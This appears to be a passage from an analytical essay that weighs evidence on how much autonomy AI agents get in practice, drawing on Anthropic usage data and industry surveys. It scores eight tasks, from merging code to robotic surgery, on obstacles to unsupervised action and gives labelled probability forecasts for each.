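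The next edition samples conversations every day, whereas earlier reports used seven-day samples, and it adds Cowork, an Anthropic product that carries out longer office tasks. Comparing automation rates across the two editions would therefore be unsafe. Automation also includes work that isn't acting in this report's sense. A request to translate a document counts as automated, but the translation changes nothing until somebody uses it. A drafted sales e-mail is likewise advice until a person or program sends it.

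Comparisons within the new edition are more useful. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and found 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. To write a blog post, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork, but gave one instruction in Claude Code. When both groups used a model from the same class, the gap was still 0.26 points. Product design therefore matters a good deal, which is consistent with autonomy being partly a choice. But some of the gap may exist because people who prefer to delegate pick Claude Code.

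Users stayed more involved in better-paid work. They took about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in conversations about tasks from the lowest-paid third. Longer tasks need more turns, so this is only a hint that people keep control of the work that matters most.

Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 90% of office and administrative tasks, but its own usage records still cover far fewer. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the US government's list, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch errors.

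Surveys suggest that many firms use AI agents but don't give them much authority. Anthropic, which sells agents, reports in *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% used them for cross-team or end-to-end processes. The 57% may include organisations where a person approves each stage.

Sources with less of a stake in agents give lower figures. The consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, found in mid-2025 that 23% of organisations were expanding their use of agents in at least one function, but no more than 10% were doing so in any single function, such as marketing or finance. That survey is old for this field, but ESMA's later survey of securities firms also found that agents with no person in the loop were rare.

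Companies also seem to be running into the problem that factory owners had with electricity. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Interviewees described reduced hiring but few layoffs. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* estimates that only about one worker in five has both the skills and an organisation that is ready, and that another tenth have the skills but are held back by their employers. Both companies have an interest in presenting customers as the obstacle, but the same explanation applies to the eye-screening software, which clinics had to fit into their working day.

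### Eight tasks

These findings support a narrower version of the original argument. Agents will act soonest where someone can undo their mistakes, where human checks would be too slow or too expensive, and where the firm that uses them bears the loss. They will act latest where checking takes little time or money and a mistake is permanent or hurts outsiders. High stakes alone don't determine when agents will act, as card payments and defibrillators show.

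The table below gives eight tasks from 0 to 2 points for each obstacle, so a higher total predicts a longer wait:

- **Undoing:** 0 if easy, 1 if partial or costly, 2 if nobody can rely on it.
- **Time:** 0 if a person would be too slow to help, 1 if the task can wait for minutes or hours, 2 if it can wait for days.
- **Loss:** 0 if it falls on whoever chose to use the agent, 1 if others share it, 2 if it falls mostly on others.
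- **Checking:** 0 if a check costs more than it saves, 2 if it is cheap compared with the harm.
- **Hardware:** 0 if the task needs none, 1 if many users own it already, 2 if somebody has to buy it.

| Task for the AI | Undoing | Time | Loss | Checking | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging routine code changes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Giving small refunds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
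| Paying invoices that match an order | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Buying goods for a shopper without confirmation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Renewing a prescription | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Deleting data from a live system | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Cutting soft tissue, with a surgeon only watching | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

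On the same scale, approving card payments scores 1, mortgage decisions score 6 and automated eye screening scores 8, which fits their histories. This is a weak test because whoever picks the scores already knows what happened. The equal weights are also arbitrary, and the total leaves out how hard each machine is to build. That difficulty is why driverless taxis took so long despite a middling score, and why surgery is likely to be automated last even though it scores the same as deleting data.

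Shopping scores high because confirming a purchase takes one tap, so shoppers gain little by giving up that step. Developers have a strong reason to stop reading the code an agent writes, because reading thousands of lines is slow.

The probabilities below are judgements, not results of the scoring. A single miss would not refute a 75% forecast. The last column gives the outcome that would count most against the reasoning behind each forecast. If AI that beats top experts arrives before 2028, the forecasts for code, refunds and invoices are probably too slow by a year or so, and the surgery forecast should change least.

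| Task | Forecast and condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Merging routine code changes | If agents' error rates keep falling, at least half of professional developers will work on teams where agents merge some changes that nobody has read by the end of 2027 (60%). | Fewer than a quarter do, despite better agents |
| Giving small refunds | If consumer law stays as it is, at least five of the ten largest US online retailers will let agents issue some refunds without staff approval by the end of 2027 (80%). | Two or fewer do |
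| Paying invoices that match an order | If banks let companies cap what an agent can spend, a quarter of large US companies will have agents paying some invoices without approval of each one by the end of 2028 (55%). | Fewer than one in ten do |
| Driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel | If no regulator halts Waymo nationwide, US services will give between 1 and 5 million paid rides a week at the end of 2028 (70%). Five million would need the old pace, doubling about every seven months. | A total outside that range |
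| Buying goods for a shopper without confirmation | If confirming still takes one tap, such purchases will make up less than 2% of online spending at the end of 2028 (85%). | More than 5% |
| Renewing a prescription | If Utah's pilot reports no serious harm, at least five states will allow AI to renew some prescriptions without a clinician's approval by the end of 2028 (55%). | No state follows Utah, despite a clean record |
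| Deleting data from a live system | Unless delayed deletion becomes standard, most developers will still require approval for it at the end of 2027 (80%). | Most let agents delete live data at once |
| Cutting soft tissue, with a surgeon only watching | If the FDA keeps its present standards of evidence, it will clear no robot that does this with a learned system before the end of 2029 (80%). | A clearance, followed by routine use in hospitals |
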